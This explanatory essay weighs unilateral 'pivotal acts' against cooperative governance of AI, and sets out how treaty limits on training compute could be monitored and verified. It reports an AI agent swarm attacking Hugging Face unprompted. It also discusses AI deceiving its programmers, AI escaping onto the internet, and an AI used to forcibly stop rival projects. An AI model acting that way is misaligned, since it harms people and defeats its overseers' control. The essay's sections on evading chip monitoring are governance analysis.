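# Can bounded AI tasks support cooperative governance in place of unilateral decisive action?

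## What are decisive acts and bounded AI tasks?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work people do, and superintelligence means a system that does it far better than any person. Some researchers expect that such a system could kill or permanently disempower humanity if it is not "aligned", meaning that its goals match the ones its makers intended. Building one aligned system would not remove this danger, because another company or government could build an unaligned one a few months later. Proposals for dealing with later builders fall roughly into two camps. In a decisive act, the first group with a powerful and controllable AI uses it to stop everyone else. In a cooperative process, many states and companies achieve the same protection by agreement, and AI systems help with limited tasks, such as checking that the parties keep their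 word.

### The decisive act

The usual term for a decisive act in the literature is "pivotal act". Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry on an explanatory website that carried much of Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on AI alignment, defines it as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. The bar is deliberately extreme, to keep people from stretching the term to cover whatever they already work on by arguing that it helps the economy or mathematics and so indirectly helps with AI. Neither curing cancer nor proving the Riemann hypothesis qualifies. The entry compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck in which the aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for fatal. A card that changes the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal, while one that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is very welcome but not pivotal.

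Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) uses the term in the narrower sense that matters here, for a large task, done with a powerful AGI, that prevents other people from building an unaligned AGI that destroys the world. He argues that weaker and weaker groups become able to build AGI because AI chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He estimates that two years after the leading group becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. In his view, if all the powerful groups held back, they would only delay the danger unless hardware and software progress both stopped worldwide. He concludes that the leading group has to use its head start, while only one or a few groups have AGI, to stop the others from building one that destroys the world.

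Yudkowsky's stock example is "burn all GPUs", in which an AGI builds nanomachines (machines at the scale of molecules) that find and burn graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI computing. He says he does not advocate this. He chose it as a mild overestimate of how much power a real decisive act would take, and because every such act he knows of lies outside what people are willing to discuss in public. The example is incomplete as a plan because factories could make new chips, so the machines would have to keep burning them, or the group would have to use the delay to put something more durable in place.

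That last point has caused confusion. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, a post on the LessWrong forum, complains that people had begun to use the phrase for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. One commenter replied that a delay can count if it comes with a second plan for using the extra years to achieve lasting safety.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, explained in *MIRI's 2017 Fundraiser* how such an act fits into a larger strategy. MIRI thought that to reach a good future, humanity would first need a long stable period in which to work out what it wants. Before that period could begin, somebody would have to end what MIRI calls the acute risk period, the years in which AGI carries a significant chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Ending it would take some new technology, which MIRI thought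 would most likely come from an AGI that automates "a reasonably small set of concrete science and engineering tasks". MIRI wanted this AGI to have only the capabilities it needed for the job, because it expected every added capability to make alignment harder.

So bounded AI work has a place in the decisive-act plan too. The plan differs from a cooperative process in who acts, and with whose consent. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who disputes the plan, illustrates this in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022). He imagines a much more secure internet and a network of devices that use electromagnetic pulses to shut down any hardware that seems to be running rogue AI. He would call this a pivotal act if a single institution imposed it on the world, and a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed a part of it, even though the end state would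 be the same. Arbital's list includes a case close to this line, a unified world government with a powerful monitoring regime for dangerous technologies, which it classes as borderline for mattering on its billion-year scale.

### Bounded tasks

Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* calls a goal a task if an AI can satisfy it as fully as possible by working on a bounded part of space, for a limited time, with a limited amount of effort. "Make as many paperclips as possible" plainly fails, because more effort always gives a better result. Other goals fail less obviously. In the Disney cartoon of the sorcerer's apprentice, Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron, and it floods the workshop. Suppose that he had given it a deadline of 1 pm and this scoring rule:

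U = 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full, and U = 0 otherwise.

One cauldron, one deadline and a highest possible score do not make this task bounded for a machine that maximises its expected score. Such a machine maximises the probability that the cauldron is full, which never quite reaches 1 because the camera might be faulty or the memory corrupt. One more bucket might raise the probability from 0.9999 to 0.99991, so the machine keeps pouring. Arbital's solution is to change the decision rule and leave the score alone. The machine finds any plan with an expected score of at least 0.95, carries it out and does no more. However, a plan that fills the cauldron by flooding the whole building is also acceptable under this rule, and the rule does not cover anything the machine might do after 1 pm. The designers have to limit side effects separately.

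For governance, it helps to define a bounded task slightly more widely than Arbital does, so that the definition covers the system's surroundings as well as its goal. A bounded task in this sense has a fixed goal, limited access and a defined end, after which the system stops. For example, an AI might read one data centre's power logs for March, report whether they match what the operator declared, and shut down. The people who set up such a task can limit the AI's goal, its access or its underlying capability, and these three kinds of limit are easy to confuse.

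A narrow goal limits what the system is trying to achieve, as in the repaired cauldron rule.

Restricted access limits what the system can see and affect. Arbital's *Pivotal act* entry describes an extreme case, a sealed AI that can output only proofs of theorems that people have chosen in advance. A simple program checks each proof and then discards it, so the people outside learn only that the theorem is provable. The AI could be brilliant, but such tight restrictions limit its usefulness, because there is no obvious way to save the world by learning that a few chosen theorems are provable.

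Weak capability limits what a system could do even if it had other goals and were not contained. Google Maps is safe in this way, and so, in Arbital's example, is a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it. Yudkowsky calls such systems "passively safe" because nobody has to keep a safeguard working. This kind of safety is harder to achieve when designers want a system that is strong in one subject and weak in another. Arbital's *Limited AGI* points out that a general system has no separate hand-built modules for thinking about cars and planes, so designers can't set its ability in each at a different level. *AGI Ruin* gives a similar example, in which any method for driving red cars also works for blue ones.

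*Bounded AI might be viable*, another forum essay, applies the word "bounded" to the system. It looks for a "Goldilocks zone" of capabilities, and contrasts this with AI on which nobody can put a justified upper limit that rules out catastrophe. Calling a *task* bounded doesn't imply that the model doing it has limited capabilities. A model that can write computer viruses can also be used to compare two lists of chip serial numbers on a machine with no internet connection, and that task is bounded even though the model is highly capable. A weak system can also have an unbounded task. For example, a crude spam program has an open-ended goal and unrestricted internet access, and only its crudeness limits the harm it does.

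If the isolated machine turns out to have a network connection and the model is pursuing something other than the comparison, the strong model is as dangerous as it would have been with no task, while a weak model would cause only minor trouble. The definition leaves open how strong a model the governance tasks need.

### Compute, chips and clusters

Most plans for restraining AI by agreement focus on hardware, so understanding them requires a few computing terms. An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a computer combines with an input to produce an output. Training means adjusting those numbers over many examples until the outputs are good. Inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Compute is the amount of computation that training or inference takes. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a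 single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. (A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second.) An AI chip is a processor that does enormous numbers of these operations at the same time, and a cluster is a group of such chips connected fast enough to work together on one job.

For the language models now in common use, engineers estimate compute with two rules of thumb:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

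inference FLOP ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens processed

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one) takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, a realistic figure for a good AI chip of the early 2020s, a cluster of 10,000 chips would finish in about 17 days, and a cluster of 1,000 in a little under six months. Producing a 1,000-token answer with the finished model takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, or half a second of one chip's time. Real inference is more complicated, since a large model may not fit in one chip's memory, but an answer still takes far less compute than training. Because training a large model occupies so many chips for weeks, negotiators can consider a compute threshold, an amount of compute above which a developer must declare a training run, open it to inspection or not start it.

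### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Suppose a group of states agrees to forbid training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, and a company in one of them owns the 10,000-chip cluster just described. The company declares that it only runs finished models for customers.

Monitoring means collecting evidence about what the company does. Inspectors might read the electricity meter, count the chips and copy the usage logs. They would find that, in 90 days of full use, the cluster had done about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times the limit.

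Verification means judging from that evidence whether the company kept the rule. The total is not enough to decide this, because the same chips do both training and inference. A total of three times the limit could come from one forbidden training run or from some 150 billion permitted answers to customers. To tell which, the inspectors need evidence about what the chips were computing, which is the evidence a company most wants to keep private.

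Enforcement is what the other states do to stop, reverse or penalize a violation. They might cut off the supply of new chips, impose sanctions or, in the extreme case, threaten force. Even with perfect measurements and a correct verdict, they may lack the will or the means to do any of this.

The three are easy to confuse when AI does part of the work. An AI inspector that can only report its finding has far less access than an AI that can switch off a data centre, even if the same model does both jobs.

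### Five families of governance task

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) makes the fullest case for deliberately building AI tools for this kind of work before the market does. Forethought, a research organisation, sorts helpful applications into tools for understanding what is coming, tools for coordination, and tools aimed at particular risks, such as screening systems that stop people from synthesising pandemic viruses. It argues that AI progress will produce both dangerous and protective capabilities, and that speeding up a protective tool by even a few months could put it in place before the danger it protects against. Developers could do this by collecting specialised training data, writing benchmarks for tasks such as negotiation, or persuading whoever controls the compute to devote some of it to these tools. Forethought adds that one group can usually do this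 alone, whereas delaying a harmful technology may take a consensus. It recommends first automating self-contained work with clear inputs and outputs, which is close to the definition of a bounded task.

With some rearrangement, this grouping gives five families of task. Verification comes directly from Forethought, which suggests that AI systems could serve as arms inspectors that both sides trust not to leak secrets. At the 10,000-chip cluster, an AI inside the building would read the company's confidential logs and send out only the word "kept", "broken" or "unclear". This is an example of structured transparency, an arrangement that reveals an agreed answer and as little else as possible.

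Monitoring chips and compute provides the evidence for such verdicts. Forethought mentions better monitoring systems only in general terms. One specific task would be to compare chip sales, customs records and electricity use across a country and flag sites such as a warehouse that draws 30 megawatts although its owner has declared no AI chips.

The hope is that a forecasting system with a strong public track record could bring rival parties' expectations closer together. Two governments might ask it the same question, such as how likely someone is to match today's best model with a tenth of the compute within two years.

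AI could support negotiations, where each side hides its real minimum terms and both may miss a deal they would have accepted. An AI could take in both sets of terms confidentially and report only whether they overlap. Forethought also imagines systems that work through many possible agreements and estimate how different coalitions would see each one.

Forethought does not list institutional capacity-building as a separate category, but it does suggest that people could partner with existing institutions that hold key functions, such as democratic oversight, and help them automate. For example, an inspectorate with forty staff might receive several thousand declarations a year in a dozen languages. An AI could translate them, check each against the previous year's, and draft follow-up questions for a human inspector to send.

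## What would cooperation have to achieve to make a decisive act unnecessary?

Yudkowsky's argument for a decisive act is also an argument against relying on weak, harmless AI. If he is right, all the governance tasks just described could work as designed and somebody would still build the system that kills everyone. *AGI Ruin* rests this argument on several premises, and Yudkowsky's best-known critic accepts more of them than one might expect.

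### Why Yudkowsky thinks weak AI can't do the job

He starts from the claim that engineers could not learn from failure as they normally do, because an unaligned AI above some level of ability would kill everyone the first time it failed. He thinks experiments on weaker systems help only in part, because he expects some problems, such as an AI behaving well to deceive its programmers, to appear only in systems already close to dangerous.

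The next premise is that later builders impose a time limit. A developer who builds only a weak and safe AI does nothing to stop them. Yudkowsky compares such an AI to a sponge, which is very safe but does not prevent Facebook AI Research, his usual example of a careless competitor, from destroying the world six months later. So somebody has to do something large enough to stop every later project.

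Yudkowsky argues that nothing able to do something that large is "passively safe in virtue of its weakness". If a weak AI could do it, the plan would need little more intelligence than people already have, so people could carry it out today. They can't, because the other projects don't want to be stopped and are about as capable as anyone who might try to stop them. An AI that breaks this deadlock has to find moves that people could not find, and an AI able to do that is dangerous if its goals are wrong. Yudkowsky compares such a system to a nuclear core, which melts down unless its designers actively keep it stable.

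Training makes this worse because developers usually make a system reliable by letting it fail many times where failure has little consequence, and they can't do that for a task like burning all the world's GPUs. The AI would have to succeed in conditions very unlike its training, and remain aligned in them. MIRI's revised edition of *AGI Ruin* replaces the term "pivotal act" with "pivotal use" of AI, but keeps the argument.

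The step from "large" to "dangerous" depends on the targets resisting. Closing a data centre takes far less power if the country's government wants it closed, since the government can get a court order and have the electricity cut off. The argument therefore gives good reason to think that no weak AI can overpower unwilling rivals, but much weaker reason to think that no weak AI can help willing governments restrain companies on their own territory.

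Yudkowsky argues that joint restraint only postpones the danger and that limited help from AI is too weak to matter. His example of such help, an AI let loose on Twitter to improve public debate with scientifically literate arguments, is easy to dismiss. Checking whether a declared cluster is secretly training a forbidden model is also a modest task, but it contributes to an agreement backed by states.

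### Critch's two replies

Andrew Critch's first reply, in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), concerns what happens long before anyone acts. He agrees that AGI could cause human extinction and that, if other projects carry on, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI eventually. But he denies that the first group to succeed should therefore attack the rest by hacking their computers, destroying their hardware with tiny robots, running mass media campaigns against them or threatening them.

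A company with such a plan would have to hire people who are comfortable with it. Critch predicts that they would distrust outsiders and, as the company grew, one another. Once they held a powerful technology, they would feel pressure to use it before a rival could shut them down or prepare a defence. Staff change jobs, so rival companies would learn of the plan. Those companies would fear for their property and even their physical safety, and would hurry and take more risks to develop the technology first. The plan therefore does damage as soon as a company adopts it, even if the company never carries it out.

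This is a forecast about how people behave in organisations, and Critch had no case to test it on because, by his own account, the successful AI companies of 2022 did not have the plan. It still seems plausible. The effect would be smaller for a group that decided to act only at the last moment, because its rivals would have had nothing to fear until then.

He thinks humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as devices that emit electromagnetic pulses, in case an AGI escapes onto the internet or a reckless country builds one. But he objects to AI developers being the ones who plan this. He argues that they have another option, because well before AGI they will have surprising capabilities that they can show to influential outsiders, who can then help bring in regulation.

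Critch's second reply is that many institutions can produce a protective outcome together. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he quotes and agrees with Yudkowsky's passage on the lack of weak pivotal acts, but he draws the opposite lesson from it. He argues that nobody should try to protect the world single-handedly if only a dangerous system could do so. A distributed process can go one piece at a time and doesn't alarm everyone else. Critch concedes that it's usually harder to get a result through many actors than through one, and he doesn't predict that humanity will manage it. He claims only that the attempt is safer and more practical than a solitary one.

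### The replies to Critch

Yudkowsky answered in the comments on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. He asked who would run Critch's network of pulse emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use on countries that refused. He said he had chosen the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such things are, and that a plan sounds gentler when its author leaves it vague. Other commenters said that the monitoring software would have to be complicated enough to recognise a rogue AI, and that software that complicated can probably be hacked. They also said that if American emitters responded to a false alarm about a machine in China, the response would look like an attack.

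A more basic objection is that cooperation may not be feasible. A commenter on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* pointed out that people who favour decisive acts picture a world like the present one, where they are worried and most organisations are not. Calling the problem the United Nations' job gains them nothing if they can't make it care. Other critics brought up gain-of-function research, in which biologists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. The world had not banned this research, even though its hazard is easy to understand and no giant industry depends on it. That is reason to doubt that governments would do better with AI, where the danger is harder to see and the profits are enormous.

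One critic claimed that aiming to act alone raises the chance of success by several orders of magnitude, even after allowing for the hostility it provokes. Because no probability can exceed 100%, even a hundredfold advantage would mean that the cooperative route has at most a 1% chance. Nobody in the exchange gave an estimate for either route that would support such a figure.

Another commenter distinguished two meanings of "safer". A cautious project may be less likely to cause a disaster itself, yet no less likely to be followed by one if its caution lets somebody else cause it. Critch's argument about fear and racing mainly concerns the first meaning. To show that caution also makes a later disaster less likely, he would need to show that the cooperative process is likely to work.

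A further objection was that a pivotal act doesn't have to be unilateral, and that a moratorium governments agreed to would count as one if it held. AI systems built for limited tasks could strengthen the moratorium, for example by improving computer security and tracking compute, and could keep medical research moving while it lasted. The reply was that governments would never agree to use enforcement tools of superhuman power, so in practice whoever used them would take most of the world by surprise. The dispute is partly about what "pivotal act" means. Both sides could accept an agreement that states enter freely and enforce with good tools, but they disagree about whether states can reach one before it's too late.

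### Five requirements

The objections to Critch are a fair guide to what a cooperative process has to supply. The gain-of-function example is about persuading governments, and Yudkowsky's questions about the emitters are about terms, monitoring and force. His older point, that restraint only buys time, is about how long the arrangement lasts. That gives five requirements:

1. Shared recognition of the danger. The governments that control most of the chips and researchers have to believe in it strongly enough to give something up. They needn't all have the same theory of how AI could go wrong, but one large holdout is enough to keep the race going.
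2. Agreed terms. "Slow down" is not a rule that anyone can be caught breaking. The parties have to settle which training runs or uses they forbid, and who decides in doubtful cases.
3. Detection of violations. Somebody has to notice forbidden work while there is still time to act, including work at sites that nobody has declared.
4. An effective response. Other states have to be able to stop the violator before it finishes, and be willing to do it. Their options run from cutting off chips to sabotage.
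5. Endurance. The arrangement has to last until the danger is dealt with, most obviously because researchers have learned to align powerful systems.

Each of these is necessary. If governments recognise the danger, sign a precise treaty and detect every breach, but nobody is prepared to act on the findings, the treaty will not prevent the dangerous system from being built. If everything works for three years and then a new government withdraws, the time gained is worth something only if researchers used it well.

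The first four requirements have to be met before anyone can build the dangerous system, but the fifth has no fixed deadline because it depends on how fast alignment research goes and how quickly the compute needed for a dangerous system falls. A decisive act would be unnecessary if all five requirements were met. It would also be unnecessary if the danger were much smaller than Yudkowsky thinks, but then most of the cooperative process would be unnecessary too.

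Bounded AI tasks address some items on this list better than others. Forecasting is relevant to recognition, negotiation support to terms, and monitoring and verification to detection, while better-staffed institutions might help an agreement last. AI can assemble the evidence for a response, but governments have to decide whether to act on it and bear the burden of acting.

### How likely are all five together?

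Suppose, purely for illustration, that each requirement has an 80% chance of being met and that the five are independent, so that success or failure in one tells you nothing about the others. Then

P(all five) = 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

If all five components must work and each independently has an 80% chance, the overall chance of success is about 33%. Making detection certain while the other four stayed at 80% would raise the total only to 41%. For an 80% chance overall, each of the five would need about 96%.

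But they are not independent. A frightening accident, or a convincing demonstration, could improve several of them at once. Say there's a 70% chance of an event that alarms the major governments, that each requirement then has a 95% chance, and that without the event each has only 45%. Every requirement still has an 80% chance overall, because 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.8. The chance that all five hold is now

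0.7 × 0.95⁵ + 0.3 × 0.45⁵ ≈ 0.55.

The requirements also affect one another directly. A state will sign more readily if it expects to catch cheats, so better detection makes terms easier to agree on. Other links make success harder. Strict terms protect more and are often easier to check, but fewer states will accept them. And if an agreement prevents disasters for ten years, voters may conclude that there was never much to worry about. If each of the five requirements has an 80% chance of being met, the chance of meeting them all could be anything from zero, if the failures never overlap, to 80%, if they always do. The 33% figure is useful mainly as a warning against judging the whole plan by its most promising part.

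A decisive act depends on its own chain of conditions, though the phrase suggests a single event. The group has to reach powerful AI first, with enough of a lead to use it, and keep its own government from seizing the system. The AI has to be aligned on the first critical try. The act has to stop every rival project, including the hidden ones. Its effect then has to last, even though every government may regard the group as an enemy and try to rebuild the chip factories. Critics have suggested that the group would need to defeat the world's armies or become a government itself.

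At 80% each, these five steps also have a combined probability of 33%. Yudkowsky would not accept 80% for alignment, since he writes in *AGI Ruin* that current techniques are not on course to give even a modest chance of survivors. With alignment at 10% and the other steps at 80%, the total is about 4%. The total for cooperation is also about 4% if governments have only a 10% chance of recognising the danger in time. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which is less likely, a company in a hurry aligning a very powerful AI at the first attempt or rival governments agreeing in time.

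Failed talks are also easier to recover from than a failed decisive act. Diplomats can try again the next year, unless a catastrophe comes first, and another accident might make the parties more willing to agree. A group whose AI turns out to be misaligned halfway through a decisive act can't try again. However, an agreement that fails without anyone noticing may be worse than none, because the honest parties will have slowed down while the cheat did not.

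### Who wants a cooperative slowdown

In 2022, the idea that AI companies would ask outsiders to help restrain them was mostly Critch's hope. In late July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* counted chief executives and chief scientists among the first 1,134 signers, and the total soon passed 1,200. The signers wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

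The signers ask for less than the headlines suggested. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that the letter does not call for a stop or a pause. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who strongly supports the request, describes it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* as preparation for coordinating later. In terms of the five requirements, the signers recognise the danger and want somebody to work on the means of dealing with it, but they leave the terms open.

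Fortune (2026) suggested that the regulatory climate might explain the letter's careful wording. Export controls had forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of one of its models. Those measures restricted access to finished models, not training, but they show that a government can use ordinary means to hold back a leading developer on its own territory.

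Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. The letter's wording also fits an assurance problem, in which each side would gladly hold back if it could trust the others to do the same. Reliable detection might be nearly enough in an assurance problem, because nobody wants to cheat on a partner who is keeping the deal, but in a true prisoner's dilemma the parties also need a response that removes the advantage of cheating. Public statements can't show which problem the companies face, and a company that is raising money on the promise of better models has reasons to cheat that its employees may not share.

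That September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, for two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet. Critch had predicted roughly this mechanism, in which visible capabilities win support for restraint, although here an accident revealed the capabilities.

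Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so they could check whether a company follows its own safety practices and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as compliance can be verified. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it.

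The first step is a promising way to detect breaches, because an evaluator inside the building can see things that satellites and electricity meters would not reveal. But it covers only companies that let evaluators in, and an evaluator who reports a breach may have no power to stop it.

Amodei wants cooperation to last for much less time than Yudkowsky's argument requires. He hopes for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and believes that alignment research could greatly reduce the risk in that time. A short-lived agreement might be enough if he is right about alignment, but if Yudkowsky is right, the world would be in the same position two years later, except that chips would have improved. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly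 because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

Some advocates of restraint find this inadequate. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts without argument that careful operation and moderate caution can make the risks very small. He adds that Anthropic pushes its rivals to race by racing to stay in the lead.

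The more serious rejection comes from the governments whose agreement the plan needs. According to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected the slowdown with the words "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. The charge has some basis, since Amodei wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China during the slowdown, as The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The US and Chinese governments did set up a channel for reporting AI incidents that autumn, but this falls far short of agreeing to limits.

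One way round the deadlock is to start with domestic regulation. An earlier plan from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put international coordination before serious domestic regulation. Its *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the reverse order may be better. It also defines "pacing" more exactly, as controlling when developers within a given jurisdiction may build AI above a specified level of capability. A country can adopt such a rule without waiting for its rivals, but it risks falling behind them.

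## How can limits on AI training be checked?

A limit on AI training has to be written down before anyone can check it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, November 2025) sets out such limits in draft treaty language. The limits are strict enough to strain every method of checking now available, which makes the draft a good reference case, although Scher and colleagues admit that the political will to sign it does not exist.

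### What the MIRI draft forbids

The draft treaty bans the development of superintelligence, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it, so the working rules limit compute. No one may carry out a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP must report it beforehand and show the code and data to the treaty's technical body. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only training methods from an approved list. Smaller runs need no permission. Further training of models that predate the treaty has a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP, because many of these models are publicly downloadable and cannot be recalled.

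These limits are low. The treaty would forbid a training run the size of the one for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024 that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues wanted a margin for better algorithms, which get more out of the same compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a report for the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, compares eight proposals, four of which would ban training runs above a stated size. MIRI's limit is the lowest of the four. One of the others sets the limit at 10²⁵ FLOP, and the remaining two set it at 10²⁷.

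The draft makes its limits checkable by controlling the chips. It measures clusters in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing speed of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Any cluster above 16 units, worth roughly $500,000 in 2025, must be in a facility the government has declared. Governments get 120 days to find and register these clusters. After that, they must update the register every 90 days and announce any transfer of chips two weeks ahead. Owners keep their chips and can still run existing models. If the monitors can't tell what some chips are doing, the operator must switch them off.

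### How large is a forbidden run?

Take a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the draft's limit, on chips that each deliver 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds ≈ 2.9 million chip-days.

A developer could do this with 29,000 chips in 100 days. The chips alone would cost about $900 million at the draft's prices. They would draw about 29 megawatts continuously, based on Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100-equivalents.

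A site like that is hard to hide, mainly because of its heat. A building for 10,000 chips needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor, but it has to get rid of 10 megawatts of heat through cooling towers or large chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so an array of towers beside a small building stands out in a satellite picture. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a program by Joshua Clymer that classifies sites as data centres. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. They acknowledge that this evidence is weak, and intelligence agencies may well do better. Chip sales also leave records, and many builders, electricians and engineers know the site exists.

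But all this assumes the owner isn't trying to hide anything. A government could put the chips in a former aluminium smelter, which already has heavy power lines, so Scher and colleagues suggest visiting every smelter. If the owner conceals the site, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, a range that includes the 29,000 in the example. The owner could also spread the chips over 29 sites of 1,000 each and link them over long distances. Each site would then need only a chiller like those in hospitals and supermarkets.

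The smallest run that the draft forbids is much harder to detect. At 10²⁴ FLOP, it takes 290 chips running for 100 days. Those chips cost about $9 million and draw 0.3 megawatts. The fact that big training runs are conspicuous therefore doesn't show that anyone could check compliance with MIRI's limit.

| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | Power draw | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Draft's target for registering it | Outward signs |
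|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3 hours | day 1 | large cooling plant, heavy power lines |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 1.2 days | day 1 | cooling towers or large chillers |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 12 days | day 10 | ordinary commercial chillers |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 117 days | day 100 | fits in a 12-metre container |
| 16 | 0.02 MW | 2 years | year 2 | almost none |

The times come from the draft and assume about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second from each chip, which is 2.5 times the speed in the example above. At that speed, the 10²⁶ run would need only about 12,000 chips. For most cluster sizes, the target date is close to the time a cluster of that size would need to finish a forbidden run. The dates, which are in an appendix, conflict with the treaty's text, which gives governments 120 days to register every cluster above 16 units.

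### Counting chips and finding out where they are

Satellites won't find a cluster of 290 chips, so monitors have to track the chips themselves. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend this over searching for secret data centres, partly because a few companies make nearly all the chips. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates around 90% of the most advanced processors. Three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Monitors could record each chip at the factory and follow it through packaging and shipping to its final rack. If a factory shipped 100,000 chips and declared facilities received 97,000, the 3,000 missing chips would need an explanation.

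Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to work with today's supply chain, because governments could, as a last resort, halt production at the handful of plants involved. Scher and colleagues concede that China's growing chip industry makes this harder, since the monitors would need the same access to factories there.

A count that starts now misses the chips that companies have already sold. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but has located facilities that hold only 15% of the total. They think further work could trace many of the rest and leave about a million unaccounted for. A million chips is enough for 34 clusters of the size in the example. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably already brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China by 2025. Police and regulators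 in each country would have to find the old chips through sales records, interviews and sting operations, and other governments would have to believe that they had really looked.

Scher and Thiergart think on-site inspection can begin immediately if governments let inspectors in. Inspectors would count the chips at a declared site, put up cameras and check that nothing leaves. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, already works this way, with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Inspectors would learn little about what the chips compute, however, and routine visits would cover only declared sites.

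The MIRI draft provides for challenge inspections of suspicious sites that aren't on the list. A government must open the site within 24 hours, and the others may demand this up to 20 times a year. But each inspection needs the consensus of an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection on its own territory. The draft also has both countries run their own intelligence efforts, and a veto would look suspicious. The veto still leaves a worrying gap, because the other countries would fear hidden projects in these two the most.

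Servers could also estimate a chip's location without anyone visiting it. A server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away, and using several servers can narrow this down. This method doesn't reveal what the chip is computing, and a chip that doesn't answer might be broken, switched off or hidden.

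The weak point in verifying a chip's location is its secret key. An owner who extracts the key can put it in another device and fake the location, so Scher and Thiergart think the method probably has to wait for chips that resist tampering better. Scher and colleagues would already use location software against smugglers and private owners but wouldn't rely on it against a determined state. Current chips also need an update before they can support location verification, and their owners can decline to install it.

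### Finding out what the chips compute

Even if inspectors know about every chip, they still have to tell training from inference. One way is to measure from outside. Power meters give an estimate of how hard the chips worked. Network taps, which copy the traffic between chips, reveal more, because chips that train a model together keep exchanging corrections to all its parameters. For a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, one full exchange is 200 gigabytes, while a 1,000-token answer to a customer is a few kilobytes.

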